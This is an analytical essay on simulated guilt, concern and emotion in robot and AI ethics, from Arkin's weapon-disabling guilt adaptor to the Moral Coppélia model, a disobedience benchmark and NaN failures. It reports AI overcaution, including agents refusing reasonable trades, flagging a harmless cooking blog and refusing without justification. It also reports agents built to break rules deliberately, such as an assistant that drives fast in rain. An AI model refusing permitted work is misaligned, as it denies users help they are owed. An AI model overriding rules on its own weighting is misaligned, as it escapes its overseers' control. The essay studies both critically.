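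The formula comes from a statistical model of human guilt that Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck published in 2003. It belongs to item response theory, which examiners use to relate a candidate's ability to the difficulty of a question. In the guilt model, the "question" is a situation:

log-odds that a person feels guilty = a × (β − θ)

Here β is the situation's power to induce guilt, θ is the person's guilt threshold, and a is a weight for the situation. If a is 1 and β exceeds θ by 2, the person has about an 88% chance of feeling guilty.

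Arkin and colleagues kept the right-hand side of the equation but used it as the amount of guilt, so the same situation would give the robot 2 points. This change matters because the robot's points keep adding up from one event to the next, whereas a person's probability of feeling guilty cannot exceed 100%, however terrible the event.

The inputs to β also changed. Smits and De Boeck considered whether people felt responsible and whether they thought they had violated a norm. The robot's β is a weighted sum of four measures of damage, plus a term for the operator's criticism. The designers chose the weights arbitrarily and described them as placeholders, so the constants, unlike the equation itself, don't come from research on human guilt.

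The weight a has also changed and now depends on the military necessity of the mission. It is 1 when necessity is low, 0.75 when it is medium and 0.5 when it is high. The same unexpected deaths therefore produce half as much guilt on a high-necessity mission as on a low-necessity one.

Weapons fall into classes by destructive power, and each class has its own guilt threshold. The most destructive class has the lowest threshold, so the robot loses its largest bombs first. When guilt reaches its maximum, the robot loses every weapon but can still do reconnaissance. Guilt can only rise during a mission, and a disabled weapon stays disabled until people have reviewed what happened or an operator intervenes.

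### Two strikes

The team demonstrated the adaptor with a simulated unmanned helicopter that carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun while patrolling two zones. The maximum guilt is 100 and the mission has medium importance, so a is 0.75.

In the first zone, the helicopter predicts no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings, and drops a guided bomb on an enemy unit. Ground forces then find two dead noncombatants, and the robot detects a badly damaged civilian building. The adaptor calculates its guilt as follows.

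| Component | Amount | Weight | Guilt after scaling by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond the allowed level | 1 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Damage to buildings beyond the allowed level | 1 | 25 | 18.75 |
| Total | | | 57.75 |

The amounts in the third and fourth rows show how far off the prediction was, on a scale where 1 is a small underestimate. The published sum omits the robot's threshold and the operator's term, in effect setting both to zero. It also treats infinity times zero as zero, although that product is undefined in ordinary arithmetic.

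A guilt value of 57.75 is above the threshold for the bombs, so the helicopter can no longer use them and flies on. In the second zone it attacks with a Hellfire missile and again kills more noncombatants than it predicted. This raises guilt to the maximum and disables the remaining weapons.

Nearly all the guilt from the first strike came from the error in predicting the two deaths, which contributed 37.5 points, while the deaths themselves contributed 1.5. If the robot had predicted both deaths and the governor had accepted them as proportionate, they would not have triggered the adaptor. The value therefore measures the error in the robot's damage estimates more than the harm the robot has done. Such errors are a sensible reason to take away its largest bombs, but "estimate error" would be a more accurate name for the value than "guilt".

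The number of points also depends on the mission's importance. The same strike would have produced 77 points on a minor mission and 38.5 on a vital one. A robot whose predictions are equally poor on both would keep its weapons longer on the vital mission, where the governor also tolerates more civilian harm.

### The operator's override

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) explain that the governor's decision sets a single true-or-false variable, permission to fire. To stop an attack, an operator can override the governor by immediately setting this variable to false, as with an emergency stop.

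To allow an attack that the governor has refused, two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must each send a coded authorisation. The operator must also read an explanation of every prohibition the attack would violate and tick each one, and the system then notifies higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues did not recommend using this override and suggested that it might be wise to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

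The proposed logic is flawed because it combines the governor's decision with the operator's override through an exclusive-or, so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator uses the override to stop an attack, and a moment later the governor also withdraws permission because a bus has driven into view. If the override is still on, the two refusals cancel out and the weapons can fire. A separate stop switch that always blocks firing would avoid this.

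Guilt can only restrict this robot, but operators may be able to lift those restrictions, provided they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review.

### What a wrong guilt value cannot do

The main advantage of a restrict-only design is that a wrong guilt value cannot license an act the governor forbids. Guilt can only remove actions from the set the governor allows, so every action left to the robot is an allowed one, whatever the guilt value.

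If a fault keeps guilt at 0, the governor still checks every attack, as it would without the adaptor. If a fault keeps guilt at 100, the robot cannot fire. Neither fault lets it bomb a building it has recognised as a hospital. By contrast, the permitting version of the home-care robot would open the bedroom door on a faulty concern reading of 0.75.

Engineers can check this property without agreeing on any of the constants, which is a considerable advantage because small changes in constants greatly altered the home-care robot's behaviour. They only have to confirm that no part of the program uses guilt to add an action, so the property is also a natural candidate for formal verification, a mathematical proof about how a program behaves.

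The guarantee covers only the acts that the governor recognises as forbidden. If the robot mistakes a wedding party for a group of fighters, the governor may approve the attack, and a low guilt value will not stop it. Removing an option can also leave the robot with a worse one. The simulated helicopter killed more noncombatants with a missile after losing the use of its bombs. Similarly, a home-care robot that is no longer allowed to open the bedroom door a crack to speak might shout through it and frighten the woman inside.

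### Harm first, and then inaction

The robot's own assessment can raise its guilt only after it has done unexpected harm, a problem that Arkin acknowledged, according to LaGrandeur. The governor is supposed to prevent the first harm, so the fair comparison is between a robot that keeps all its weapons after a serious mistake and one that loses some of them. Arkin and colleagues argue roughly this when they say that being able to lay down arms after an unexpected event is better than having no such mechanism. They are right about a second strike, but the mechanism does not help the people killed in the first.

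Guilt also depends on the robot's own estimates of harm before and after an attack. Bodies the robot fails to see don't add to its guilt, and in the simulation ground forces found the two dead. A robot that always predicted terrible harm would accumulate little guilt, because the harm it observed would rarely exceed its prediction. The governor would refuse many of its attacks because the predicted harm was too high, but it tolerates more harm for the most important targets, so the robot could keep both its permission to attack them and its weapons.

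Outside war, the most important problem is inaction. The governor's rules include obligations, so a robot that guilt has disarmed may break those rules by failing to act. Arkin's team treats holding fire as the safer mistake, which is usually reasonable when the alternative is killing someone. Holding fire is less clearly safe if soldiers under attack are relying on the robot to defend them.

In the home-care case, inaction is often the dangerous choice. Suppose the robot's guilt runs from 0 to 1 and rises by 0.05 whenever the robot intrudes on the woman more than it expected to. At 0.3 it may no longer open her door a crack, and at 0.6 it may no longer wait in the hall outside her room. If it makes this mistake once a week and guilt cannot decrease, it loses access to the hall after twelve weeks. Every restriction has worked as intended, and the robot has never entered the bedroom against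 the rule. But when she falls in the thirteenth week, the robot is in the kitchen and may not hear her.

A review follows a military mission, but a home-care robot's work has no natural end, so its designer would have to schedule reviews. A carer might check the guilt record every week and restore permissions that the robot should have. The designer would also need a list of actions that guilt can never remove, such as messaging the carer or calling an ambulance. The list keeps the original guarantee, because nothing on it breaks a rule, and removes the worst of the guarantee's side effects. The robot still could not enter the bedroom if the carer failed to answer.

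### Matthias and Sharkey

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias rejects the idea of a governor, arguing that the comparison with a steam engine leaves out a conflict of interest. An engine's owner wants it to run steadily and has no reason to defeat the governor, but an army may want its armed robot to fire when the governor would prevent it, and the army also chooses which governor to install. Matthias concludes that effective control is impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

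The two-person override and the automatic notices partly address this by making it harder to break the rules quietly. Leaving out the override would help more. But the army would still write the rules, choose the weights and set the importance of the mission, and it could make guilt almost irrelevant by giving every component a tiny weight. The restrict-only guarantee protects much less against an owner who wants a permissive machine than against errors in the guilt value.

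Matthias also objects to treating ethics as a feedback loop that detects departures from a correct action and reduces them. He thinks this leaves out conscience and dissent, and that the proposal does not properly distinguish laws, principles of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. Arkin and colleagues had already written that a robot has a right, and even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. In Arkin's survey for the Army, 59% of respondents agreed that an autonomous robot should have such a right. However, the governor can block only actions on its list of prohibitions, whereas a human dissenter may object to the list itself. Simulated guilt does not provide a way to object to the list, because it responds to failed predictions. Arkin's team planned to add prohibitions through reviews after missions, but had not implemented this.

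Arkin and colleagues replied more directly to an earlier argument by Matthias that nobody can fairly take the blame for a learning machine whose behaviour they cannot predict. They kept opaque forms of machine learning out of the ethical components, allowed the rules to change only between missions, and required the system to explain every change to the operator. Matthias remained unconvinced about armed robots. He told Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, that their use would be defensible only in an alternative universe.

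The computer scientist Noel Sharkey made a more practical objection, that robots lack both the sensors and the common sense to distinguish civilians from combatants. Arkin's team concedes most of this. They assume accurate identification of targets and admit that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. They expected machines eventually to do better than people, thanks to faster processing, a wider range of sensors and networks that combine many viewpoints. Even if they are right, the guilt value cannot compensate for poor recognition in the meantime. A robot that mistakes a civilian for a fighter before an attack may well make the same mistake when it counts the dead, in which case it would register no error and its guilt value would not rise.

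### From soldiers to caregivers

Arkin always intended the approach to be used outside war as well. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he hoped to add compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse to robots that look after children and elderly people, to preserve the dignity of those in their care.

Jaeeun Shim and Arkin later adapted the governor for a robot that sits with a Parkinson's patient and their caregiver. The disease can stiffen facial muscles, so a caregiver may think an interested patient is bored or hostile. Their "intervening ethical governor" monitors for signs of trouble, such as an angry outburst or a patient who has withdrawn from the conversation, and applies rules that determine when the robot steps in.

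The military governor mainly stops actions, so inaction is its default and its safer mistake. The version for caregivers must also start actions, because a robot that sits quietly while a patient is humiliated has failed at its task. Related work in Arkin's laboratory proposed estimating the patient's shame and the caregiver's empathy, so it focused on the emotions of the people in the room. A robot that lost permission to speak whenever its own guilt rose would be of little use to the patient or the caregiver.

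Arkin's later work gave emotion a larger role. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, describe a project on robots that have to reconcile conflicting advice from different ethical theories. An outline of the idea, *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next*, proposes that moral emotions should guide the choice when, for example, duty-based and consequence-based theories disagree. Emotions used this way can lead the robot to do something one of the theories forbids, so the simple guarantee of the restrict-only design no longer applies.

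### Ten trades and a cooking blog

A machine that becomes more restricted after every mistake may end up too cautious to be useful. In *Emotional Cost Functions for AI Safety*, Mopgar (2026) looked for this problem in language-model agents. The agents, which had no governor and no weapons to lose, received a record of past losses and had to decide whether to make another trade.

Every agent had lost $8,000 and then $30,000, but each received this history in a different form. The first got only the amounts and numerical penalties of 0.08 and 0.30. The second got a plain description of what went wrong, including a failed drug trial. The third turned the losses into a first-person story of suffering, carried that story into later decisions, and assessed its own "dread" before each response. Mopgar does not claim that the agent felt anything. Each agent then considered a very risky trade and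 a moderate one, and the procedure ran ten times.

| Form of the history | Risky trade | Moderate trade |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical penalties | Refused 10 times | Refused 9 times, took a smaller position once |
| Plain description | Refused 10 times | Took a smaller position 10 times |
| Story of suffering | Refused 10 times | Took a smaller position 9 times, refused once |

The agent with numerical penalties was clearly more cautious about the moderate trade. If the form of the history made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the numerical and plain-description agents would occur in about one in 8,000 experiments. But the plain description did at least as well as the suffering version, so the result does not show that an emotional story helped.

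The experiment also doesn't show that numbers necessarily make an agent too cautious. The numerical agent never learned why its trades had failed, so it couldn't know that the moderate trade lacked the same warning signs. A fairer test would have given it both the penalties and the reasons for the failures. The ten runs repeated the same two trades, so they show how consistently an unnamed model responds to those prompts, but not how it would handle a wide range of decisions. Whether refusing the moderate trade was a mistake depends on the experimenter's judgement, since the agents never learned how it turned out.

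A second test used content moderation. Each agent had once removed a sound piece of health journalism and once allowed a post that led to serious injury. The numerical agent flagged a harmless cooking blog in three of five runs, while the other two agents allowed it every time. This result points in the same direction, but a split that uneven between two agents would arise by chance about one time in six.

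In another experiment, which ran only once, the suffering agent went through four losses in a crisis-support role, the last of which was a death. After each loss, it talked to the same person, who was having a difficult year but was not in danger. Its average dread rose from 0.25 to 0.75 after the first loss and then stayed there. Arkin's guilt value would have kept rising as long as each loss was worse than predicted. But the dread ratings had only a few levels, so a gradual increase could have gone undetected.

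The finding about missing causes suggests a similar problem in restrict-only designs but does not show that one exists, because Arkin's adaptor compares a number with a threshold and does not use a language model to interpret it. A guilt total of 57.75 does not record that a bomb was dropped too close to a building, so the helicopter loses the use of its bombs even over open desert. A home-care robot whose guilt came from opening the bathroom door without knocking would likewise lose permissions at the bedroom door, where it may have done nothing wrong. A designer could keep a separate guilt value for each kind of mistake, or store the cause beside the number, so that the robot loses only the permissions it has misused and a carer can see why.

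## What happens when simulated emotion can permit an exception to a rule?

If simulated guilt can only restrict a home-care robot's actions, it could keep the robot out of the hall on the day the woman fell. A design that lets emotion permit exceptions could allow the robot into a room that a rule forbids it to enter. Some designers include emotion in a sum alongside moral principles, while others let it change the threshold at which the robot stops obeying.

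### The trolley and the footbridge

Moral Coppélia, a 2012 program, takes the first approach. It began as a purely rational adviser on medical dilemmas, with four principles in descending order of importance: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being fair. For each possible action, the program multiplies the importance of each principle by an estimate of how well the action serves it, then adds up the results. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues report in *Moral Coppélia* that the program reached the same conclusions as expert ethicists in six simulated medical cases.

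The rational version could not reproduce a well-known pattern in human judgement. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people would divert it. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people refuse, although one person would die to save five in both cases. The team therefore made morality one of three terms in a larger score:

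satisfaction = w₁ × morality + w₂ × usefulness for the agent's own goals + w₃ × expected emotional state

The last term runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the action is expected to bring the agent's emotions close to levels the designer has marked as desirable. The emotional side comes from Silicon Coppélia, a model of how people respond to artificial characters, which Hoorn, Baier and colleagues later set out in full in *Silicon Coppélia and the Formalization of the Affective Process*.

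Pontier and colleagues give no weights for the two dilemmas, but invented numbers show how the formula separates them. Suppose acting scores 0.7 for morality in both dilemmas and doing nothing scores 0.5. For emotion, flipping the switch and doing nothing both score 0.5, while pushing a stranger scores 0.1. This example leaves out the agent's own goals, and the weights for morality and emotion add up to 1. If emotion has a weight of 0.25, pushing scores 0.55 overall and doing nothing scores 0.50, so the program pushes the stranger. If emotion has a weight of 0.4, pushing scores 0.46, so the program refuses. The program flips the switch at both weights, but it stops pushing the stranger once the weight of emotion rises above one third.

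The program spares the stranger, as most people say they would, but for the odd reason that pushing him would put the program itself in a bad emotional state. Pontier and colleagues think people react more strongly to the stranger because he is standing close by, and they apply the same idea to nursing. A carer who has to choose between taking one patient to the toilet and feeding five others might choose differently if the one patient were her daughter. Most people would forgive a parent for putting her daughter first, but a care-home robot with a similar attachment to one resident might leave five others hungry.

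Pontier and colleagues also tested the model on people. They asked 153 participants how likely they would be to make a criminal choice in four scenarios, tuned the model to half of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The full model, with moral, rational and emotional factors, predicted better than any of the three alone. Emotion therefore helps predict when people will break the law. This is useful to criminologists, but it is little reason to build a robot that decides in the same way. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they describe purely rational models as prescriptive and so unable to account for all the moral choices people make. Yet they also recommend the combined system as a "moral stop button" for future machines.

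### The bedroom door as a weighted sum

The home-care robot could use the same kind of score. Suppose its designer gives the two options at the bedroom door these values.

| Option | Morality | Expected emotional state |
|---|---|---|
| Go in | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Stay out | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Staying out scores slightly higher on morality, because the woman has not given permission and may be fine. Going in scores higher on emotion, because waiting in the hall would leave the robot's concern high. If emotion has a weight of 0.24 and morality 0.76, going in scores 0.548 and staying out scores 0.552, so the robot stays in the hall. If the designer raises the weight of emotion to 0.26, the two totals swap and the robot goes in, even though the woman, the thud and the rule are the same.

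Any procedure for making exceptions has a point where its decision changes, even a simple rule such as "go in after one minute of silence". But a designer can ask nurses whether one minute is too long, while it is much harder to ask them whether emotion should have a weight of 0.24 or 0.26.

Reassuringly, the agent's current emotion normally doesn't affect which action Moral Coppélia chooses. The program predicts the agent's emotion after each action by mixing its current emotion with a stored estimate of the action's effect on it. The current emotion contributes the same amount to every prediction, so it normally cancels out when the program compares the options. A robot that was already agitated before the thud would therefore be no more likely to enter. To change the decision, someone would have to change the stored estimates or the weights.

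The moral part of the program can also justify an exception by itself. A later version treats autonomy as the product of freedom from interference and the capacity to make an informed, considered choice. This version agreed with Dutch judges in medical cases, including some in which the judges allowed short-term coercion so that a patient could regain the ability to decide. An unconscious woman cannot make a considered choice about her bedroom door, so a robot that detected she was unconscious would not need emotion to infer that the rule had lost much of its purpose.

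### Shame on the user's behalf

In *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*, Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013) designed a software assistant that plans a driver's route and speed. It has to decide which traffic rules to follow, and the researchers wanted it to decide as its user would. Some users would happily break a rule to arrive sooner.

For each rule, the assistant calculates three numbers between −1 and 1, representing how well obeying serves the user's goals, how much the user cares about the fine or reward, and what emotions breaking the rule would bring. A weighted average of the three is the assistant's willingness to comply. If the average is above 0.1, the assistant obeys the rule. If it is below −0.1, the assistant deliberately does the opposite of what the rule requires. Otherwise, the assistant plans the journey as if the rule did not exist.

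The emotional number combines shame with hope or fear. Shame equals the importance society attaches to the rule, and can only favour obedience. Hope and fear depend on the likely consequences of breaking the rule, so hope can favour a violation.

In the main example, it is raining heavily and drivers must slow down. The user likes to show off a fast new car, so obeying scores −0.9 for self-interest. Fines are low, which gives a score of 0.25. The emotional score is 1, the maximum, because the rule is very important and the user would hate to cause an accident. With equal weights, the average is about 0.12 and the assistant slows down. If the weight of emotion falls from 1 to 0.94, the average drops just below 0.1 and the assistant ignores the rule. If it falls below about 0.41, the assistant deliberately drives fast in the rain.

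The fear calculation also has a flaw. It multiplies the badness of each consequence by its probability, then divides by the sum of the probabilities. If there is only one consequence, the probability cancels out, so a 1% chance of an accident produces the same fear as a 25% chance. If the chance is zero, the formula divides by zero. A home-care robot using this formula would compute the same fear for a very unlikely fall as for a probable one.

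Criado and colleagues simulated the rainy drive 1,000 times with different areas, fines and accident risks. Assistants that considered only the user's self-interest never chose to slow down. Those that considered only emotion slowed down almost every time and never deliberately broke the rule. In a second set of simulations, with random rules and goals, the emotional agents were again the most obedient. When every rule was important, they obeyed almost all of them, and the researchers advise against using purely emotional agents in such settings. Emotion therefore mainly discouraged rule-breaking, although the formula also allows emotion to encourage it. No users took part, so the simulations show how the formula behaves but not whether users would agree with the assistant's choices.

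An example in the same paper shows how hope could go wrong. Criado and colleagues write that pregnant women often don't wear seat belts because they believe this is safer for the baby, although doctors advise wearing them. An assistant with the same belief would calculate hope from it, and that hope would count in favour of breaking a rule that protects both mother and child.

The shame calculation is also simpler than human shame. In an experiment with people, *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (2025) found that the amount of harm affected guilt more than shame, while responsibility for the harm affected shame more than guilt. The assistant's calculation leaves out responsibility, so it would produce the same shame for a driver who chose to speed and one whose accelerator had jammed.

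The emotions in this design are the user's, as the assistant predicts them. Criado and colleagues say they did not set out to build emotional agents. The assistant recalculates the emotions for each rule, so they don't build up or decay over time, as the home-care robot's concern does.

### A robot that refuses orders

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built a simulation called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, in which a person gives a robot orders, some of them dangerous. The robot can obey, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse. It can refuse bluntly, with a neutral explanation, with an expression of concern, or with an offer to do something safer. Refusing breaks the rule of obedience, but it is often the safer choice.

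The robot gets an imperfect estimate of each order's risk, and its tolerance for risk depends on the user:

threshold = base + a × (1 − trust) + b × (1 − valence), cut off at 0 and 1

Valence is how pleasant the user's mood is, and trust is how much the user trusts the robot. The base is normally 0.5, while a and b depend on the type of user. Kuzmenko and Shvai specify that valence and trust are predictions about the person, not emotions or beliefs of the robot.

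The paper states that low trust or a bad mood raises the threshold and makes the robot more inclined to refuse. But the simplest policy in the benchmark refuses when the estimated risk is above the threshold, so a higher threshold makes refusals rarer. If a and b are both 0.2 and trust is 0.5, a cheerful user with a valence of 0.8 gives a threshold of 0.64, and an angry user with a valence of 0.1 gives 0.78. When an order has an estimated risk of 0.7, the robot refuses the cheerful user and obeys the angry one. Anyone who reuses the formula has to resolve this contradiction first, because it determines whether a user's anger makes the robot more or less likely to obey.

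Kuzmenko and Shvai based the simulated users' reactions on a survey of 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine. Each participant read ten short scenarios in which somebody gives a robot a risky order, such as a supervisor telling it to carry a crate that exceeds its rated capacity. For each scenario, the participant saw one of three responses, chosen at random: the robot obeyed, refused and expressed worry, or refused and offered a safer option, such as fetching a dolly. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it expressed worry and 6.20 when it offered an alternative. Every order in the survey was clearly dangerous, so the ratings don't show how people react when a robot refuses a reasonable request.

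The benchmark compares several fixed policies with an agent that learned by trial and error. It measures harm as the share of risky orders that the robot obeyed and that led to a safety violation.

| Policy | Harm | Refusals per episode | Justified refusals | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 70.2% | 0 | – | 0.16 |
| Fixed risk threshold | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% | 0.26 |
| Threshold that depends on mood and trust | 25.9% | 10.7 | 86% | 0.42 |
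| Formula fitted to the survey | 24.9% | 10.8 | 87% | 0.52 |
| Learned agent | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% | 0.98 |

Letting the user's mood and trust move the threshold increased trust but did not make the robot safer. Under this policy, the robot also chose between worried and constructive refusals, and in the simulation an explained refusal directly raises trust. The gain may therefore come entirely from how the robot refused. The share of justified refusals should also be interpreted cautiously, because the benchmark uses the moving threshold to decide which refusals were justified.

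The learned agent was far safer than any fixed policy, but it refused nearly twice as often, and more than a fifth of its refusals were unjustified. Kuzmenko and Shvai trained four versions with the same basic algorithm: a plain one, one with a memory, one that could not obey when the risk was high, and one that was penalized if violations exceeded a set budget. With familiar types of user, harm ranged from 1.3% to 1.9%.

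The stress tests added disturbances, such as noisier risk estimates, and three new types of user. One disturbance reversed the effect of the user's mood on the threshold. Harm rose to between 8.3% and 11.4%, and average trust fell to between 0.46 and 0.58. The version that could not obey high-risk orders did best in both settings. According to the paper's abstract, this restriction eliminated unsafe compliance, but harm still occurred in 1.3% of risky orders with familiar users and 8.3% in the stress tests, perhaps because the robot has only an estimate of the risk.

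The best evidence for affect comes from agents that could not see the user's mood. Without this information, the plain agent's harm rate rose from 1.7% to 3.1% with familiar users and from 9.9% to 12.0% in the stress tests. But the plain agent also refused much less often in the stress tests, 18 times per episode instead of 27.9, so some of the benefit of affect may come from general caution instead of better judgement about particular orders.

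Removing the options to ask for clarification or propose an alternative did more damage. Harm rose to 5.0% with familiar users and 12.5% in the stress tests, and the agent became much worse at telling orders it should refuse from orders it should obey. For the robot in the hall, the equivalent options are calling the woman's name and messaging the carer, neither of which breaks a rule.

### An angry user and a bottle of painkillers

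A robot can also use a person's emotions only as a reason for caution. *Good Things Come in Trees* (Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a household robot that fetches objects and estimates how pleasant and how intense the user's mood is. If someone in a rage asks for a knife or for medicine that could cause an overdose, the robot usually refuses. Extreme sadness leads to extra checks, partly because of the risk of suicide. The robot also remembers recent requests and imposes a waiting period of 30 minutes after a dangerous object and four hours after a mind-altering one. Tuttösí and colleagues describe how they would test the design but report no results.

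Here an angry user can only lose access to objects, so nobody can get a knife by shouting for it. The design treats refusal as safe because the average user can fetch the object without the robot, but a woman with a broken hip cannot. If she screams for her painkillers and the robot classifies her pain as rage, it may withhold them when she needs them most. A user's emotion can therefore cause a bad decision even in a design where it can only restrict access.

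### Emotions that change an agent's goals

Emotion can also affect which rules matter to an agent by changing its goals. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (Berga, 2026) describes software for text-based game worlds shared by people and AI characters. Each character has one current emotion (anger, fear, disgust, sadness, joy or surprise) with an intensity from 0 to 1. Events raise the intensity, which fades over time, and the emotion can spread from one character to another.

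The character's emotion helps determine its next goal. Surprise can trigger exploration, joy or sadness can trigger a search for company, and anger can trigger a pursuit of power. The program finds every goal whose conditions are met and picks one at random, favouring goals with more matching conditions and a higher priority. The chosen goal lasts from one simulation step to several simulated days. Different goals make different rules important, and Berga presents this as how emotion changes which rules a character puts first. For now the effect is indirect, since emotion changes which goals are available but not their numerical priorities.

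Berga also raises each action's score when the character feels joy and lowers it when the character feels fear or sadness. In the printed formula, the amount depends only on the character's emotion, not on the action. Every score therefore changes by the same amount, so this adjustment can't change which action scores highest.

The published tests ran the reasoning component without the changing emotions, so they do not measure this effect. They do show a more basic problem. In all 50 runs, the program chose to harvest resources sustainably, whatever the character had first proposed, because several cooperative actions tied for the highest score and this one came first in the list. Only 26.8% of the results matched what Berga had expected. The live simulation adds changing emotions and some randomness, which should make behaviour more varied, but variety alone would not make the exceptions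 better.

A system like this could make the home-care robot do the right thing for the wrong reason. A thud might cause surprise, which might trigger exploration, and the robot might enter the bedroom just to explore it. Or the program might classify the thud as a threat, and fear would then make the robot retreat from the door. Berga's fear is a character's fear for its own safety, whereas a carer fears for somebody else.

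### Who can move the number?

The emotions in these designs belong to different parties, which affects how someone could change a decision without changing the facts that should decide it.

| Design | Whose emotion | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Coppélia | The agent's own | Estimates of how each action affects the agent, or the weights |
| Route-planning assistant | The user's, as predicted | Beliefs about the consequences of breaking a rule, or the weights |
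| Disobedience benchmark | The user's | The user's apparent mood or trust |
| Fetching robot | The user's | The user's apparent mood |
| Game characters | The agent's own | Events, or the emotions of other characters |

The usual argument for letting simulated emotion permit exceptions is that fixed rules fail in unforeseen situations. Criado and colleagues quote an earlier paper's claim that agents with fixed responses "have no ways to respond to unpredictable changes". The bedroom rule supports this, since its author was presumably thinking about privacy, not falls.

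However, Criado and colleagues' own simulations suggest that emotion does not supply the missing flexibility. An agent needs to know what breaking a rule would lead to before it can calculate hope or fear, so they varied how many cause-and-effect links the agents knew. When the agents knew very few, the emotional ones obeyed more rules, because they had little basis for hope or fear and shame always favoured obedience. When the agents knew many more, obedience fell slightly. An agent is likely to know few of the consequences in an unforeseen situation, so this kind of agent would fall back on the rule just when an exception might be most useful.

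In the disobedience benchmark's stress tests, agents that could see the user's mood caused somewhat less harm with unfamiliar users, which gives the argument a little more support. But those users were simulated, and the simulation's equations already linked mood to the refusal threshold.

The main objection is that anyone who can manipulate the robot's emotion can also trigger the exception. Suppose the woman's nephew wants the robot's camera in her bedroom. He could drop a heavy book by the door and make sure nobody answers the robot's call. Concern would reach 0.75, and a robot that lets concern permit an exception would go in. The same trick would defeat a plain rule that told the robot to enter after a thud and a minute of silence, so the objection isn't decisive against affect variables.

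An affect variable is easier to trigger wrongly when it adds up unrelated events. Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm also adds 0.5 to the robot's concern. Burnt toast sets off the alarm, and a minute later the robot calls the woman for lunch while she is asleep. Concern reaches 0.75, and the robot walks into her bedroom although nothing has happened there. The plain rule would have kept it out because there was no thud. The nephew could cause this deliberately by burning toast, but it could also happen by accident.

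Strong emotion can also come from a sincere mistake. In 2002, a senior Frankfurt police officer, Wolfgang Daschner, had a kidnapping suspect threatened with pain to make him reveal where he was holding an 11-year-old boy, Jakob von Metzler. German law forbids such threats. *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (2026) uses the case to argue that reason and affect both contribute to moral judgement in varying degrees, and that an immediate emotional response can conflict with the law. Daschner's urgency was understandable, but it rested on the belief that the boy could still be saved, when he was already dead. A machine's concern would likewise depend on its beliefs about the emergency, and a high concern value would not make those beliefs more likely to be true.

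The objection is therefore strongest when many kinds of event can raise the variable and the variable can suspend many kinds of rule. A designer can limit both. The home-care robot could keep a separate concern value for the bedroom that only sounds from the bedroom can raise. A high value could permit the robot to open the bedroom door, but not to unlock the front door or switch on a recording. The nephew could still fool the robot with a book, but he would gain much less from it.

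## What goes wrong at zeros, floors and ceilings?

Giving the bedroom its own concern value limits what can trigger an exception, but the robot still needs a formula that turns the value into a decision. Some formulas work in the middle of their range and fail at the ends. An invented rule illustrates most of these failures. Suppose the home-care robot may break the ban on entering the bedroom when its empathy for the woman, E, is at least twice the guilt it predicts for going in, G:

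go in if E ÷ G is at least 2

Both values run from 0 to 1. After a thud and an unanswered call, E might be 0.8 and G might be 0.2. The ratio is 4, so the robot goes in. If the woman has complained all week about intrusions, G might be 0.5. The ratio is then only 1.8 even with E at 0.9, so the robot stays out.

### Dividing by zero guilt

When the woman coughs behind the door, E is only 0.05. The robot predicts no guilt, so it has to divide 0.05 by 0, which is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Some programming languages stop with an error, but the usual standard for computer arithmetic returns infinity. Infinity is more than 2, so the robot walks in.

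Predicted guilt may often be exactly zero if the robot uses OCC's thresholds. For example, a guilt potential of 0.15 is below a threshold of 0.2, so predicted guilt is 0. A good mood can raise the threshold, so a good mood alone could lead the robot to open the bedroom door.

If empathy is also zero, the computer has to divide 0 by 0. The standard result is a special value called "not a number", or NaN. Microsoft's *Not a Number (NAN) Items*, a page of documentation for programmers, explains that any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than a number returns false. Whether the robot goes in therefore depends on how the gate is worded. The rules "block entry if the ratio is below 2" and "permit entry if the ratio is at least 2" give the same result for every ordinary number. With NaN, both tests return false, so the first rule lets the robot in and the second keeps it out.

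The second version follows a computer security principle that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which is to deny access by default and identify the conditions that permit it. A mistake in such a system tends to lock out somebody who should have access and will probably complain, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions lets somebody in, perhaps without anyone noticing. Staying out is not always safe, so the home-care robot's default should be to stay out and message the carer.

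NaN can also spread. If appraisal adds one NaN to the robot's running total of concern, the total becomes NaN and stays NaN whatever the robot hears later. Limiting the total to the range 0 to 1 may not help, because some versions of the limiting functions ignore NaN and return the limit instead. The fault then becomes a concern of 0 or 1, depending on which limit the code applies first, and either value looks like a normal reading.

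A driverless race car hit a wall in October 2020 because of an unchecked NaN ("not a number") value. Stumpf (2020), in *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall*, quotes an engineer from the team that entered it. The steering signal became NaN during a preparatory lap with a human driver, and the steering locked fully to the right. When the car received permission to drive itself, it accelerated normally and turned into the wall. The team's checks covered only valid numbers. The NaN appeared on the monitors among about 1,500 other values, but the operators were watching the warning flags, which were all green.

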